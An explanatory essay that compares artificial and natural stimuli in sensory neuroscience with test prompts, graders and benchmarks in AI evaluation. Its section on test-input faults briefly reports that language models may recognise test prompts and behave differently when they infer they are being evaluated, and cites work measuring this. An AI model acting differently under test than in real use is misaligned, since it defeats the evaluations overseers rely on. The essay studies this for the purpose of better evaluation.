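# Artificial and natural inputs in testing neural networks: what sensory neuroscience suggests for AI evaluation

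## How tones, line patterns and test prompts are used as probes

Sensory neuroscience studies how nervous systems turn light, sound and other physical signals into electrical activity. Much of what researchers know comes from artificial stimuli, which experimenters make to isolate one feature. Examples are a pure tone (a sound with a single frequency) and a grating (a pattern of parallel light and dark stripes). Outside the laboratory, animals meet natural stimuli, such as calls, footsteps and moving scenes, and descriptions of neurons based on tones and gratings have often predicted the responses to these poorly. People who test AI systems also write test inputs, score the outputs, and then make claims about how the system will behave with real users. They may face a similar problem, depending on the details of both practices.

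### Spikes, tuning curves and receptive fields

A neuron signals with spikes, brief electrical pulses that all look much alike. So to find out what a neuron responds to, an experimenter places an electrode beside it, presents different stimuli and counts the spikes for each.

*Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex* describes a typical procedure for studying hearing. In most of the recordings, a loudspeaker 8 centimetres from the animal's ear played tones a tenth of a second long, at 16, 20 or 64 frequencies between 1 and 40 kilohertz and at three or four loudness levels. The tones came in scrambled order, two per second. At that rate, 20 frequencies at four levels take forty seconds. Plotting a cell's response against frequency gives a tuning curve. Virgili and Marre (2025) explain in *Retinal processing of natural scenes* that a flat curve means the cell's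 firing carries no information about the feature being varied, while a peak means the cell is selective for it. But they also point out that the experimenter has to guess the feature before starting. If the experimenter doesn't vary rhythm, for example, a frequency tuning curve gives no information about how the cell responds to it.

A receptive field is a fuller description, recording which features of a stimulus, at which places or frequencies and delays, raise or lower a neuron's response. *Composite receptive fields in the mouse auditory cortex* traces the idea to Hartline's work on single fibres of the frog's optic nerve. Its most famous use came twenty years later, when Hubel and Wiesel recorded from the visual cortex of 24 anaesthetised cats for *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex* (1959). They shone small spots of light, often one degree across, at one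 point after another, and marked on sheets of paper where the light raised or lowered the cell's firing. They studied 45 cells closely, for two to nine hours each.

One of those cells fired more when light fell on a central region and less when it fell on the regions on either side. A large spot of light covering the whole receptive field did not change its firing. An upright slit of light, one degree by eight, made the cell fire strongly, but the same slit laid horizontally had no effect.

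A toy version with a three-by-three field of squares shows why. Each square in the middle column has a weight of +2, each square in the outer columns has a weight of −1, and the response is the sum of the weights of the lit squares. Lighting every square gives 6 − 6 = 0. A vertical bar down the middle column gives 6. A horizontal bar covers one square in each column and gives 2 − 1 − 1 = 0.

Modern receptive fields work the same way, but with many more squares and with time added. Virgili and Marre model a cell's response as r = φ(K·x), where x is the stimulus as a list of brightness values, K is the list of weights, and K·x is the weighted sum. The function φ keeps the response from going below zero, because a cell cannot fire a negative number of spikes. In hearing, the weights cover sound frequency and time, and researchers call them a spectro-temporal receptive field (STRF).

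Experimenters no longer need to map the weights by hand. One common method is to show the cell random flicker and average the images shown just before each spike. Features that drive the cell remain in the average, and the rest cancels out. In their 2005 review, *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?*, Carandini, Demb and colleagues describe this method and argue that researchers can say they know what the visual system does only once they can predict its response to any stimulus, including those found in nature.

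### Why tones, bars and gratings

Pure tones came into hearing research from physics. In the nineteenth century Hermann von Helmholtz, a German physicist and physiologist, used resonators, hollow vessels that each ring at one frequency, to separate compound sounds into their components. The cochlea, the coiled organ of the inner ear, similarly splits incoming sound into frequency bands. Because a pure tone mostly excites one band, it was an obvious stimulus for studying auditory neurons, and the frequency tuning curve became the standard description of such a cell.

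Vision researchers discovered the value of line patterns by accident rather than choosing them on principle. In his Nobel lecture, *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, Hubel (1981) recalls that he and Torsten Wiesel started with spots because spots had worked in the retina. For about a month they got almost nowhere. Then, as they slid a glass plate with a black dot on it into their projector, a cell went off "like a machine gun". The cell was responding to the faint, straight shadow that the edge of the glass cast on the retina, rather than to the dot, and it responded only within a narrow range of orientations. Bars and edges became standard probes for the visual cortex, and so did gratings, which are in effect many bars side by side.

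There were principled reasons to stay with simple patterns, though, and the plainest is that there are too many possible images to show a cell all of them. *Characterize neuronal responses to natural movies in the mouse superior colliculus* notes that a screen of only 10 by 10 pixels, with ten shades of grey, can show 10^100 different images. That is 10^20 times the estimated number of atoms in the universe. Experimenters therefore vary a few parameters and hope the results generalise.

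The generalising would be justified if the system were linear, meaning that its response to two stimuli together equals the sum of its responses to each alone. The cell's nine squares can be lit or unlit in 512 patterns, but if the cell adds up its inputs, nine measurements are enough to predict its response to every pattern. *Narrowing the gap between analytically convenient and naturalistic stimuli* (Victor, 2026) makes the general point that, for a linear system, one stimulus along each independent axis of the stimulus space is enough, and the experimenter may choose the axes.

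Experimenters can probe a cell with small spots or with sine waves. A pure tone is a sine wave in time, and in the usual kind of grating, brightness follows a sine wave across the screen. Victor gives two reasons to prefer sine waves. A tiny spot has to be very bright to get any response from a cell, and an abrupt bright flash is about the worst case for linearity, whereas a sine wave changes smoothly. Sine waves also make nonlinearity easy to detect, because a linear system driven at one frequency responds only at that frequency, so anything else in the output must come from a nonlinearity.

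Other researchers found it odd to study an animal's hearing with sounds that the animal almost never hears. Neuroethology, the study of the neural mechanisms behind natural behaviour, took shape in the late 1950s. *A perspective on neuroethology* (Beetz, 2024) names Karl von Frisch, Erich von Holst and Theodore Bullock as its pioneers. Neuroethologists played bird song to birds and echolocation signals to bats. After recording from the visual neurons of desert locusts in a dark chamber, Beetz similarly wondered what such recordings could reveal about a behaving animal, and moved on to bats. The test sounds in the bat work were echolocation signals, with background noise added later to make the scene more lifelike.

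Until the late 1990s, hearing researchers who used artificial tones had little exchange with those who used natural sounds, though each approach had an advantage the other lacked. An experimenter who changes only the frequency of a tone knows what caused the change in a neuron's firing. A bird song varies in dozens of ways at once, so the cause is hard to isolate, but the sound clearly matters to the bird. Beetz, though enthusiastic about natural settings, acknowledges that researchers can often characterise circuits better in restrained animals than in the field. Victor observes that arguments about which kind of stimulus to use still tend to end with the two sides agreeing to disagree.

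### Prompts, graders and scores

A language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces text. To evaluate a model, a tester runs it on a set of prompts and passes the answers to a grader, a procedure that marks each one. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes three kinds of grader. Some are ordinary code that checks, for example, whether an answer matches the expected one or whether software tests pass. Others are language models working from a rubric, and others are humans. Anthropic also advises running each task several times, because outputs vary from one run to the next. Neurophysiologists repeat their stimuli for much the same reason.

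Grading gets harder with agents, which are models that act through software tools over many steps. In Anthropic's example, an agent may end by writing that it has booked a flight, but success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

The marks add up to a score, which then has to support a claim about the model. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark, which is a published test set with a scoring rule, into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a well-known benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school math word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one. A model that scores well has solved those word problems, but the claim that it can reason mathematically needs further evidence.

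People usually care about how a system behaves in deployment, when real users have it. The deployment distribution is the set of inputs the system receives then, each weighted by how often it occurs. Developers' records of those conversations and tasks are called production traffic. A safety tester who reports that a model misbehaves on 2% of prompts wants that result to help predict the model's behavior on the deployment distribution, just as Carandini and colleagues want a neuron's receptive field to help predict its responses during a walk through the woods.

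The two practices are similar but differ in two ways. A spike count has no right answer, so a tuning curve only describes a neuron's responses, while a grader also judges whether a model's responses are correct. A tuning curve also shows which tones the experimenter played and where the range ended, but a benchmark score averages the results into a single percentage that doesn't show which prompts were used.

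### Three faults a test input can have

"Artificial" is a loose complaint to make about a test, because it runs together three separate faults.

An input may be *constructed*, meaning that a person or program made it for the test. Such an input may lack structure that real inputs have and that the system responds to. A set of inputs may be *unrepresentative*, meaning that it contains the various kinds of input in different proportions from the deployment distribution. This is a property of the whole set and cannot be seen in any one prompt. An input may also be *recognisable*, meaning that the model can identify it as a test and may act differently as a result. This concern does not arise with the neurons of an anaesthetised cat. Recognisability depends on the model as well as the input, so a prompt that passes for real with one model may not with another.

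AI developers draw these distinctions a little differently. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) object that the usual safety tests are too narrow, that they sample a distorted slice of possible inputs, and that models sometimes infer that they are being tested. Narrowness is a form of unrepresentativeness here, because a test that leaves out a kind of input gives it a share of zero. Their "distorted slice" includes both handcrafted prompts and selected real ones, but the two need separating, because selected real prompts can be unrepresentative without being artificial.

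Some test prompts are real user messages that developers keep because they once caused a failure. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts test set consists of production prompts that previously led a model to misbehave, and Anthropic recommends that teams begin with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures. Each of these messages is natural, but a collection of them is highly unrepresentative because it leaves out all the conversations in which nothing went wrong. Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 conversations and a tester saves a hundred of the failures. If the next model fails on thirty of the hundred, it has probably improved on those cases, but the 30% is not an estimate of how often users will see a failure.

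The same collection of text can supply either selected test prompts or a sample of ordinary use. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations that users agreed to share. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) explain in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that other researchers have built benchmarks by picking small sets of difficult prompts from WildChat, whereas they drew about 100,000 conversations at random. A random sample is more mundane, and in 3% of theirs the user only said hello.

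This kind of selection is often deliberate and sensible. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a "genuine tension" between test sets that mirror real users and sets that probe known weaknesses with enough high-risk prompts to give statistically meaningful results. The same tension appears in Anthropic's developer documentation, which recommends mirroring the real-world distribution of tasks while also including edge cases.

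In the reverse case, a machine writes a prompt that resembles real use. *CASTLE* (2026) generates search-engine queries and compares them with real users' queries on length and on the kinds of attribute they mention. Real users write short queries that name about two attributes. One of the weaker methods produced requests several sentences long, while the full method came much closer to the real distribution. *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?* (2026) compares nine ways of instructing a generator to write shopping queries. The two that specified both a personality and a style of syntax came closest to real traffic. The syntax instructions helped because they shortened the queries and removed grammatical filler.

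Without guidance, a generator can produce test questions that differ greatly from the ones people ask. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compares 1,851 machine-written questions for a university information system with questions from actual students. The synthetic questions averaged 15.7 words, compared with 6.8 for the students' questions. Class schedules accounted for 27% of the students' questions but 8.3% of the synthetic ones, and the academic calendar accounted for 7.5% of the students' questions but none of the synthetic ones. Generating more questions would not have helped, because the proportions were wrong at every sample size.

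So a constructed set can be representative, but only roughly. The search queries match real ones on the features someone thought to measure. Neuroscientists would call them matched stimuli, which are constructed inputs that share chosen statistics with natural ones but differ in other ways. Those differences may or may not matter to the system.

Finally, some real messages look like test prompts. Williams and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classify real conversations as genuine use or evaluation, and it labelled 5.38% of them evaluations. Anecdotally, these false alarms came largely from people trying out a model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments. A representative sample should include such messages in proportion to how often they occur. Mistaking them for tests does little harm to a forecast of behaviour in use, because a model that behaves better on a homework question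 it classifies as a test will do the same when a real student asks it.

Natural inputs can also come from automated systems. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures recognisability by asking a model up to 20 fixed questions about a transcript and taking the share of answers that are "evaluation". It dropped one question from an earlier set because the question assumed a human user and so mislabelled real traffic from automated systems, such as an email-sorting program.

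### The argument by analogy

With these distinctions in hand, the case for taking the neuroscience seriously comes down to four premises:

1. Descriptions of neurons obtained with artificial stimuli predicted the responses to natural stimuli poorly.
2. The cause was a general property of nonlinear systems: the description that an experimenter fits to such a system changes with the inputs used to fit it. (The name for this is stimulus dependence.)
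3. AI models share that property.
4. Tests of AI models use inputs unlike those of deployment.

If all four hold, we should expect test results to predict behaviour in real use poorly, for the same reason that tuning curves poorly predicted responses to bird song.

Each premise could be wrong on its own. The word "poorly" in the first needs a benchmark, since neurons are noisy and no model predicts them perfectly. A serious alternative to the second is that the stimuli were fine and the fitted models were too simple. If so, the lesson for AI would be to analyse test results better rather than to change the tests.

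The third premise, that AI models are nonlinear, looks like the safest of the four. Language models are deep neural networks, which interleave linear steps with nonlinear ones, and Virgili and Marre report that networks of this kind are currently the most successful models of visual neurons. But almost all complicated systems are nonlinear, so the argument requires a more specific premise. AI models must be nonlinear in a way that makes a description based on one set of inputs misleading about another, and to a degree that matters in practice.

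Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 40.7% used constructed tasks at least in part. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 17.1% sampled any of their items at random from a defined range of tasks. These figures don't measure how much each of the three faults distorts a score, and the effect probably differs among them. Bean and colleagues give one plausible case of distortion. The AIME is a mathematics contest that bars calculators, so its setters choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, and a model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

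The comparison with AI depends first on the neural recordings. If tones and gratings did not mislead the researchers who used them, there is no failure to carry over to AI.

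## What natural sounds and scenes revealed that tones and gratings had not

Until about 2000, experimenters estimated most receptive fields from neurons' responses to synthetic stimuli. Natural sounds and images are complicated, and researchers knew little about their mathematical structure, as Theunissen, David and colleagues (2001) explain in *Estimating spatio-temporal receptive fields of auditory and visual neurons*. Better fitting methods then let several laboratories test the older receptive fields against responses to birdsong, animal calls and films. How well the older receptive fields predicted those responses depends partly on how one scores a prediction.

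### Testing a receptive field on new data

A receptive field with enough weights can fit almost any recording. In *Predicting neuronal responses during natural vision*, David and Gallant (2005) modelled cells in the visual cortex of monkeys with 4,536 weights, one for each of 18 by 18 pixels at each of 14 time delays. One cell supplied 11,000 samples of 14 milliseconds each, or about two and a half minutes of data. With so many weights and so few samples, part of the fit will come from chance features of that recording that won't recur.

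The remedy is a held-out prediction test, which checks a model on data that was not used to fit it. David and Gallant fitted the weights to about 90% of each cell's recording and used them to predict the firing in the other 10%. They remark that neurophysiologists still rarely ran such tests in 2005, and that many published models therefore performed worse than their makers claimed.

Models are usually scored by the correlation between the predicted and recorded firing rates, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variance in the response that the model explains, so a correlation of 0.54 means 29%. No model could reach 100%, because a cell fires differently each time the same film is shown, and a model whose only input is the film can't predict those differences.

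The score therefore has a cap, called the noise ceiling. Suppose the film causes variance S in the cell's firing rate, and the cell's own unreliability adds variance N on each showing. Averaging over M showings reduces the noise variance to N/M, so a perfect model explains S/(S + N/M) of the total variance. If S and N are equal, the ceiling is 50% for a single showing and 91% for an average of ten. A model that scored 30% on a single showing would then have explained 60% of the variance caused by the film.

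The corrections can be large. For one cell, David and Gallant's model explained 10% of the variance in the response to a single showing. They estimated that it would explain 18% with unlimited repeats, and 25% with unlimited fitting data as well, since a short recording makes the model's weights inaccurate. Theunissen and colleagues warn that narrow time bins also lower the correlation, while wide ones inflate it, which makes scores from different laboratories hard to compare.

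A low score, even when properly corrected, doesn't show whether the stimuli or the fitted model caused it. To find out, an experimenter has to fit the same kind of model to the same cell twice, once with artificial stimuli and once with natural ones, and test both fits on responses to natural stimuli that neither fit used.

### Birdsong, calls and ripples

Theunissen, Sen and Doupe compared the two kinds of fit in *Spectral-Temporal Receptive Fields of Nonlinear Auditory Neurons Obtained Using Natural Sounds* (2000). They recorded from the auditory forebrain of zebra finches and fitted two STRFs to each cell, one using its responses to birdsong and the other using its responses to random tone pips. In many cells the two STRFs differed strikingly, and the ones fitted to song responses gave better predictions.

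Song is harder to analyze than random noise because many of its frequencies get louder and softer together, so averaging the sounds before each spike doesn't fully cancel out the ones the cell ignores. Suppose a cell responds to frequency A and ignores frequency B, but their loudness has a correlation of 0.8. The average will then give weights of 1 for A and 0.8 for B, although the true weight for B is zero.

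The solution is to divide out the correlations within the stimulus. Theunissen and colleagues write this as h = C<sub>ss</sub><sup>−1</sup>C<sub>sr</sub>, where h is the list of weights, C<sub>sr</sub> is the correlations between stimulus and response, and C<sub>ss</sub> is the correlations within the stimulus. In the example, C<sub>sr</sub> is (1, 0.8), and multiplying it by the inverse of C<sub>ss</sub> recovers the true weights, 1 and 0.

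Theunissen and colleagues checked the method on simulated linear neurons. They took the STRF of a real finch neuron, generated artificial spikes from it, and tried to recover it using song, tone pips, speech and white noise. With the correction, all four sets of sounds produced STRFs whose predictions correlated with the simulated responses at 0.75 to 0.85. So for a linear cell the choice of sounds should matter fairly little, and a large difference between a real cell's two STRFs needs another explanation.

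Theunissen and colleagues also chose the tone pips carefully. They gave the pips and the pauses between them the same average length, and the same spread of lengths, as the syllables and gaps in song. They also matched the power at each frequency to that of song. But the pips lacked song's tendency for the power at many frequencies to rise and fall together.

The 2001 paper states the result less strongly than the 2000 paper. It describes the STRFs from natural and synthetic stimuli as similar, with systematic differences that may matter for function, and it reports the same for visual neurons. The two descriptions are compatible if the size of the difference varies a lot from cell to cell, as it does in later experiments.

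Machens, Wehr and Zador (2002), in *Spectro-Temporal Receptive Fields of Subthreshold Responses in Auditory Cortex*, studied anaesthetised rats about three weeks old. The cells rarely fired. An eight-second nightingale song drew about five spikes from one of them, so the researchers recorded the voltage inside each cell, which rises and falls with input from other neurons even when the cell does not fire. They fitted an STRF to the responses to ten sounds and used it to predict the voltage during an eleventh.

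In their example, the STRF showed a cell most sensitive to frequencies between 800 and 1,600 hertz, which matched its tuning curve for pure tones. But the predictions were uneven. For a jaguar's mating call, one of the best cases, the model got the timing of the voltage bumps roughly right but their shapes wrong. It failed altogether for some other sounds, although the cell responded to them about as consistently across repeats as to the better-predicted ones.

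Machens and colleagues fitted the failing STRF to natural sounds, so the experiment is not evidence against simple stimuli, though people sometimes cite it that way. It showed that a weighted sum can predict responses to natural sounds badly even when the experimenter has used natural sounds throughout. The set was also natural only in a loose sense, since it included a jaguar and *Purple Haze* by Jimi Hendrix, neither of which a laboratory rat is likely to have heard before.

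The near silence of such cells had long puzzled researchers. In anaesthetised animals, neurons in the auditory cortex typically fired at most once, at the start of a sound, even though this part of the brain is supposed to follow speech or music. Wang and colleagues, in *Sustained Firing in Auditory Cortex Evoked by Preferred Stimuli* (2005), recorded from awake marmosets and searched for the sound that drove each cell most strongly. A cell could keep firing for as long as its preferred sound lasted, but fired only briefly at the onset of a less suitable one.

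An experimenter who played every cell the same short tones could therefore wrongly conclude that the cells respond only to the beginnings of sounds. The preferred sounds that showed otherwise were largely synthetic, such as tones and noises with rhythmic changes in loudness or pitch, and the experimenters adjusted them for each cell. The animals were also awake. The result is better evidence about the effects of anaesthesia and badly chosen stimuli than about artificial stimuli in general.

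Laudanski, Edeline and Huetz (2012) made the most careful comparison in hearing, in *Differences between Spectro-Temporal Receptive Fields Derived from Artificial and Natural Stimuli*. They recorded 92 cells in the auditory cortex of ten anaesthetised guinea pigs, all of which responded clearly to pure tones. For each cell, they played nine recordings of guinea-pig calls (purrs, whistles and chutters) and nine moving ripples, twenty times each. A ripple is a broad band of sound whose loudness follows a sine wave across frequency and drifts over time, roughly the auditory equivalent of a moving grating. The ripples matched the calls in average power, frequency content and the range of their fluctuations.

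For 42 cells, Laudanski and colleagues could fit a reliable STRF to each set. They compared the two STRFs weight by weight with a similarity index that is 1 for identical shapes and 0 for unrelated ones. The index averaged 0.15. Short recordings and the remaining differences between the sounds could have distorted the fits, so they ran the same analysis on 42 simulated neurons that were linear by design and had firing rates like the real ones. The simulated neurons averaged 0.62. The sounds and the small amount of data account for some of the mismatch, but a good deal of it must come from the neurons.

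They then used each STRF to predict responses to both kinds of sound. These are the average correlations:

| STRF fitted to | Predicting responses to calls | Predicting responses to ripples |
|---|---:|---:|
| Calls | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Ripples | 0.12 | 0.17 |

Comparing values within a column keeps the responses the same and changes only the sounds used to fit the STRF. For responses to calls, the correlation was 0.30 with STRFs fitted to calls and 0.12 with STRFs fitted to ripples. For responses to ripples, it was 0.17 with STRFs fitted to ripples and 0.08 with STRFs fitted to calls. So STRFs from natural sounds did no better on unfamiliar stimuli than STRFs from artificial sounds did.

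Comparing across the rows is riskier. The cells scored higher on calls, at 0.30 against 0.17, but so did the simulated neurons, at 0.37 against 0.26, even though they treated both kinds of sound identically. The cells' higher score therefore doesn't by itself show that they handle calls in a more orderly way.

All these scores were well below the noise ceiling. Laudanski and colleagues split the twenty playings of each call into two groups of ten, and the average responses of the two groups correlated at 0.55. Both averages contain noise, so a perfect model would correlate with one of them at about the square root of 0.55, or 0.74. The real neurons' STRFs reached 0.30 at best. But the simulated neurons' STRFs reached only 0.37 even though those neurons were perfectly linear, with somewhat noisier responses. The low absolute scores are therefore weaker evidence of complicated neurons than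 they look. The drop in each column and the gap between 0.15 and 0.62 are much better evidence.

A cell's preferred frequency in its pure-tone tuning curve generally matched the one in its ripple STRF, but not the one in its call STRF. Ripples and calls gave similar preferred frequencies in about half the cells, and ripples gave higher ones in the rest. Only 13 of the 42 cells had a ripple STRF that showed excitation at the call STRF's peak and vice versa.

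Laudanski and colleagues also tested whether bursts, quick runs of spikes that supplied at least 15% of the total, were distorting the STRFs. Removing the bursts lowered the similarity from 0.15 to 0.10, so they weren't the cause. The researchers had not matched the size of the swings in loudness, which were larger in the calls.

Scores from other laboratories suggest that the problem is worse in some brain areas than in others. Laudanski and colleagues list average correlations of 0.51 and 0.45 for the songbird forebrain, and between about 0.3 and 0.6 across several species for the inferior colliculus, a relay station in the midbrain. The figures are generally lower for the mammalian auditory cortex. In rats, STRFs fitted to natural sounds explained 11% of response power on average.

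STRFs also score low in cortex when the stimuli are artificial. Sahani and Linden (2002), in *How Linear Are Auditory Cortical Responses?*, worked out how to score a model only against the part of the response that the stimulus causes. Using random chords, they found that STRFs captured no more than 40% of that part in the layers of cortex that receive input from the thalamus. Artificial sounds did better in one songbird experiment that Laudanski and colleagues cite. Those sounds closely matched the acoustics of song and gave an average correlation of 0.69, higher than the songbird figures above.

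### Films, gratings and white noise

The visual experiments began from a limitation in how experimenters map a cell. The classical receptive field is the region where a small stimulus shown alone can change the cell's firing. A stimulus in the surrounding region does nothing by itself, but it can strengthen or weaken the response to a stimulus inside the field. An experimenter who keeps the test pattern inside the classical receptive field will never see this effect, although in ordinary life the surrounding region nearly always contains something.

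Vinje and Gallant (2000), in *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*, recorded from the primary visual cortex (V1) of awake macaques. The monkeys either looked freely at natural scenes or held their gaze still while watching films that simulated free viewing. In these films, a small window jumps around a photograph the way an eye does, so the cell receives the sequence of patches it would get during normal viewing.

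Extending the scene beyond the classical receptive field made the cells more selective. They fired during fewer moments of the film, and pairs of cells responded much less alike. A description of V1 based on small isolated patterns would therefore make the cells seem less selective and more redundant than they are when an animal looks at a real scene.

This is a real omission, but studies with synthetic stimuli had already shown that the surround matters. David and Gallant list influence from beyond the classical receptive field among the effects those studies had found, along with contrast gain control, in which a cell becomes less sensitive when contrast is high. The natural films showed how much the surround affects a cell's responses under conditions resembling normal vision.

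David, Vinje and Gallant then compared natural and artificial stimuli directly in *Natural Stimulus Statistics Alter the Receptive Field Structure of V1 Neurons* (2004). They showed awake macaques a film of the kind just described and a rapid sequence of gratings. They fitted the same nonlinear receptive field model to the responses to each, then predicted the responses to new natural film. On average, the models fitted to natural stimulation predicted these responses more than twice as accurately as those fitted to gratings, and they did better in over three quarters of the cells.

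They also found that the excitatory parts of the models, which describe the patterns that make a cell fire, stayed mostly the same. The changes were mainly in inhibition. Under natural stimulation, the cells often showed stronger suppression a little after the initial response, and the patterns that suppressed them shifted. These changes accounted for the whole difference in accuracy, so the models built from gratings had missed much of what suppresses the cells.

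Talebi and Baker's *Natural versus Synthetic Stimuli for Estimating Receptive Field Models* (2012) compared natural images with two artificial inputs, white noise and short bars, on simple cells in area 18 of the cat's visual cortex. (A simple cell has fixed excitatory and inhibitory zones, like the cell in the three-by-three example.) White noise often drove the cells weakly and gave noisy estimates of their receptive fields. Short bars and natural images both gave clear estimates that predicted the cells' responses well.

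The models that Talebi and Baker fitted to natural images held up best on other kinds of stimulus, and they also predicted the tuning curves for gratings well. In the guinea pigs, by contrast, an STRF lost about half its accuracy or more when tested on the other kind of stimulus, whichever kind it was fitted to. Talebi and Baker's result supports using natural images, but also bars, and it suggests that some of the case against artificial stimuli applies specifically to white noise.

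White noise favours no particular pattern, so it is a sensible baseline for testing what natural scenes add. Almasi, Meffin and colleagues (2020) showed anaesthetised cats both kinds of image, matched for overall contrast, and fitted a model that allows a V1 cell to have several filters. Each filter is a separate set of weights with its own nonlinearity, and the cell combines their outputs. A cell needs only one filter if it responds to a single pattern in a single place, and more if it responds to several patterns.

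*How Stimulus Statistics Affect the Receptive Fields of Cells* (2022) reports that natural scenes revealed about twice as many filters as white noise did, and mostly produced higher spike rates and quicker responses. More spikes make a filter easier to detect, but the difference in spike rates did not account for the extra filters. The more likely cause is that natural scenes contain much stronger examples of the features these filters pick out. The filters found with white noise were not wrong, but an experimenter who had only those results would have thought the cells simpler than they are.

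This kind of difference already appears in the eye. In *Spatial adaptation of primate retinal ganglion cells between artificial and natural stimuli*, Vystrčilová, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) analysed recordings from marmoset retinal ganglion cells, which carry the retina's output to the brain. They fitted models to the cells' responses to white noise and to naturalistic films. Models whose spatial weights came from either kind of stimulus predicted responses to the other kind less accurately than models trained directly on that other kind.

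The change depended on cell type. A ganglion cell has a centre and a surround that opposes it. Natural films strengthened the surround in all four types that Vystrčilová and colleagues studied, but the centre grew larger only in OFF midget cells, one of the types that respond to darkening, and stayed about the same size in the others. A correction that works for one cell type could therefore be wrong for another.

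The choice of stimuli for testing a model matters separately from the choice of stimuli for fitting it. *Context Matters*, a 2012 study of macaque V1, measured how much of the cells' spiking the stimulus could account for, using a flexible description of both the receptive field and its surround. The average was 11% for gratings, 8% for moving bars and 4% for natural films. These figures are on a different scale from David and Gallant's, but the ranking is informative. A laboratory that both fits and tests its models on gratings will get a respectable score that overstates how well the models predict responses to natural scenes.

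### What the simple stimuli got right

V1 cells mostly kept their excitatory tuning when experimenters switched from gratings to natural films, and Talebi and Baker could predict cells' responses to gratings from their responses to natural images. Cells that prefer vertical gratings, for example, seem to prefer vertical edges in photographs too. At least in vision, these results don't support the suggestion, mentioned by Mante, Bonin and Carandini (2008), that artificial and natural stimuli might engage entirely different mechanisms. If they did, we could learn almost nothing about natural vision or hearing from decades of tuning curves.

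Frequency tuning was consistent between artificial and natural sounds in the rats, but not in many of the guinea-pig cells. Both experiments used anaesthetised animals and linear STRFs, so neither explains the disagreement. However, Machens and colleagues recorded voltages, while Laudanski and colleagues counted spikes. Machens and colleagues also claim only a general agreement in frequency range, which is easier to satisfy than a match between exact peaks.

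Work with simple stimuli also led to ideas that turned out to work on natural scenes. Many V1 cells are complex cells, which respond to an edge of the right orientation wherever it falls within the receptive field. A weighted sum of the brightness at each point can't describe such a cell, because brightness at any one point sometimes raises the response and sometimes lowers it, and the effects cancel. Researchers learned about complex cells from bars and gratings, and developed the energy model to describe them. In this model, the cell responds to the amount of contrast at its preferred orientation and stripe width, regardless of where the stripes lie.

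David and Gallant tested a version of that idea on 72 V1 cells in awake macaques. They converted each frame of a natural film into a list of its contrast at each orientation and stripe width, discarding position, and then fitted a weighted sum of those values to each cell's responses. For one complex cell, an ordinary linear receptive field showed no tuning and explained 3% of the variance in held-out responses, while the model using the converted frames showed clear tuning for vertical patterns and explained 37%. For a simple cell, whose response depends on position, the ordinary model explained 29% and the converted one 14%.

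After correction for both kinds of noise, the linear model explained an average of 21% of the variance in cells with enough data, and the converted model explained 40%. Both were fitted to the same natural films. The converted model did better because it incorporated a fact about complex cells that experimenters had discovered with artificial patterns. This is one reason Rust and Movshon attributed poor predictions to the models.

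Researchers differ on how inadequate simple artificial stimuli are. *Broadband visual stimuli improve neuronal representation and sensory perception* (2025) calls a limited set of simple stimuli inadequate for identifying the key properties of visual responses. Theunissen and Elie, in *Neural processing of natural sounds*, argue that natural sounds are the best way to probe hearing. Almasi, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *How do stimulus statistics change the receptive fields of cells*, say more modestly that bars and gratings give "only partial descriptions". *Recent advances in understanding the auditory cortex*, a 2018 review, describes STRFs as invaluable even though those estimated from synthetic sounds differ from those estimated from natural ones.

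Most of the evidence suggests that tones and gratings gave partial results rather than misleading ones. Grating experiments usually identified a V1 cell's preferred orientation correctly, but they predicted its firing in natural scenes less than half as well as a model fitted to natural films. The guinea-pig cells are the main exception. Tones were misleading there because they often gave the wrong preferred frequency for calls.

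However, changing the stimuli would not have closed most of the gap. David and Gallant's better model was fitted to natural films and treated complex cells sensibly, but even with generous allowances for noise it left 60% of the variance unexplained.

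## Why a description of a system depends on the inputs used to obtain it

The guinea-pig cells that Laudanski and colleagues recorded often had one STRF for calls and a different one for ripples. This can happen because an STRF summarises a cell's behaviour over a particular collection of sounds. *Understanding Auditory Spectro-Temporal Receptive Fields and Their Changes with Input Statistics* defines an STRF as the weights that best approximate a linear relationship between sound and response within a given set of stimuli. Some algebra shows when the choice of set matters.

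### The best weighted sum for a given set of inputs

Let s be the list of stimulus features at one moment and r the cell's response, both measured as differences from their averages. Let P be the input distribution, meaning the possible inputs and how often each one occurs. The experimenter wants the weights w for which w·s predicts r with the smallest average squared error under P.

At the best weights, the leftover error r − w·s is uncorrelated with every feature. If it were correlated with one of them, a small change to that feature's weight would reduce the error further. For all the features together, this condition is C<sub>ss</sub>w = C<sub>sr</sub>, where C<sub>ss</sub> is again the covariances within the stimulus and C<sub>sr</sub> those between stimulus and response. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of C<sub>ss</sub> gives

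w = C<sub>ss</sub><sup>−1</sup>C<sub>sr</sub>

Theunissen and colleagues applied this correction to birdsong and noted that it is ordinary linear regression. Both covariances are averages under P, so we might expect w to depend on P too.

The description of a linear cell doesn't depend on the inputs used to obtain it. Suppose r = β·s plus noise that is independent of the stimulus. Then C<sub>sr</sub> = C<sub>ss</sub>β, the two copies of C<sub>ss</sub> cancel, and w = β for any P. Meyer, Williamson and colleagues (2017) state the same result in their review *Models of Neuronal Stimulus-Response Functions*: if a neuron's average response is linear, regression gives an unbiased estimate of its weights under any stimulus statistics.

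The one condition is that C<sub>ss</sub> must have an inverse (that is, have full rank). It has no inverse if one feature is an exact weighted sum of the others throughout the set. For example, if two frequencies always get louder and softer together, no amount of such data can show which of them drives the cell.

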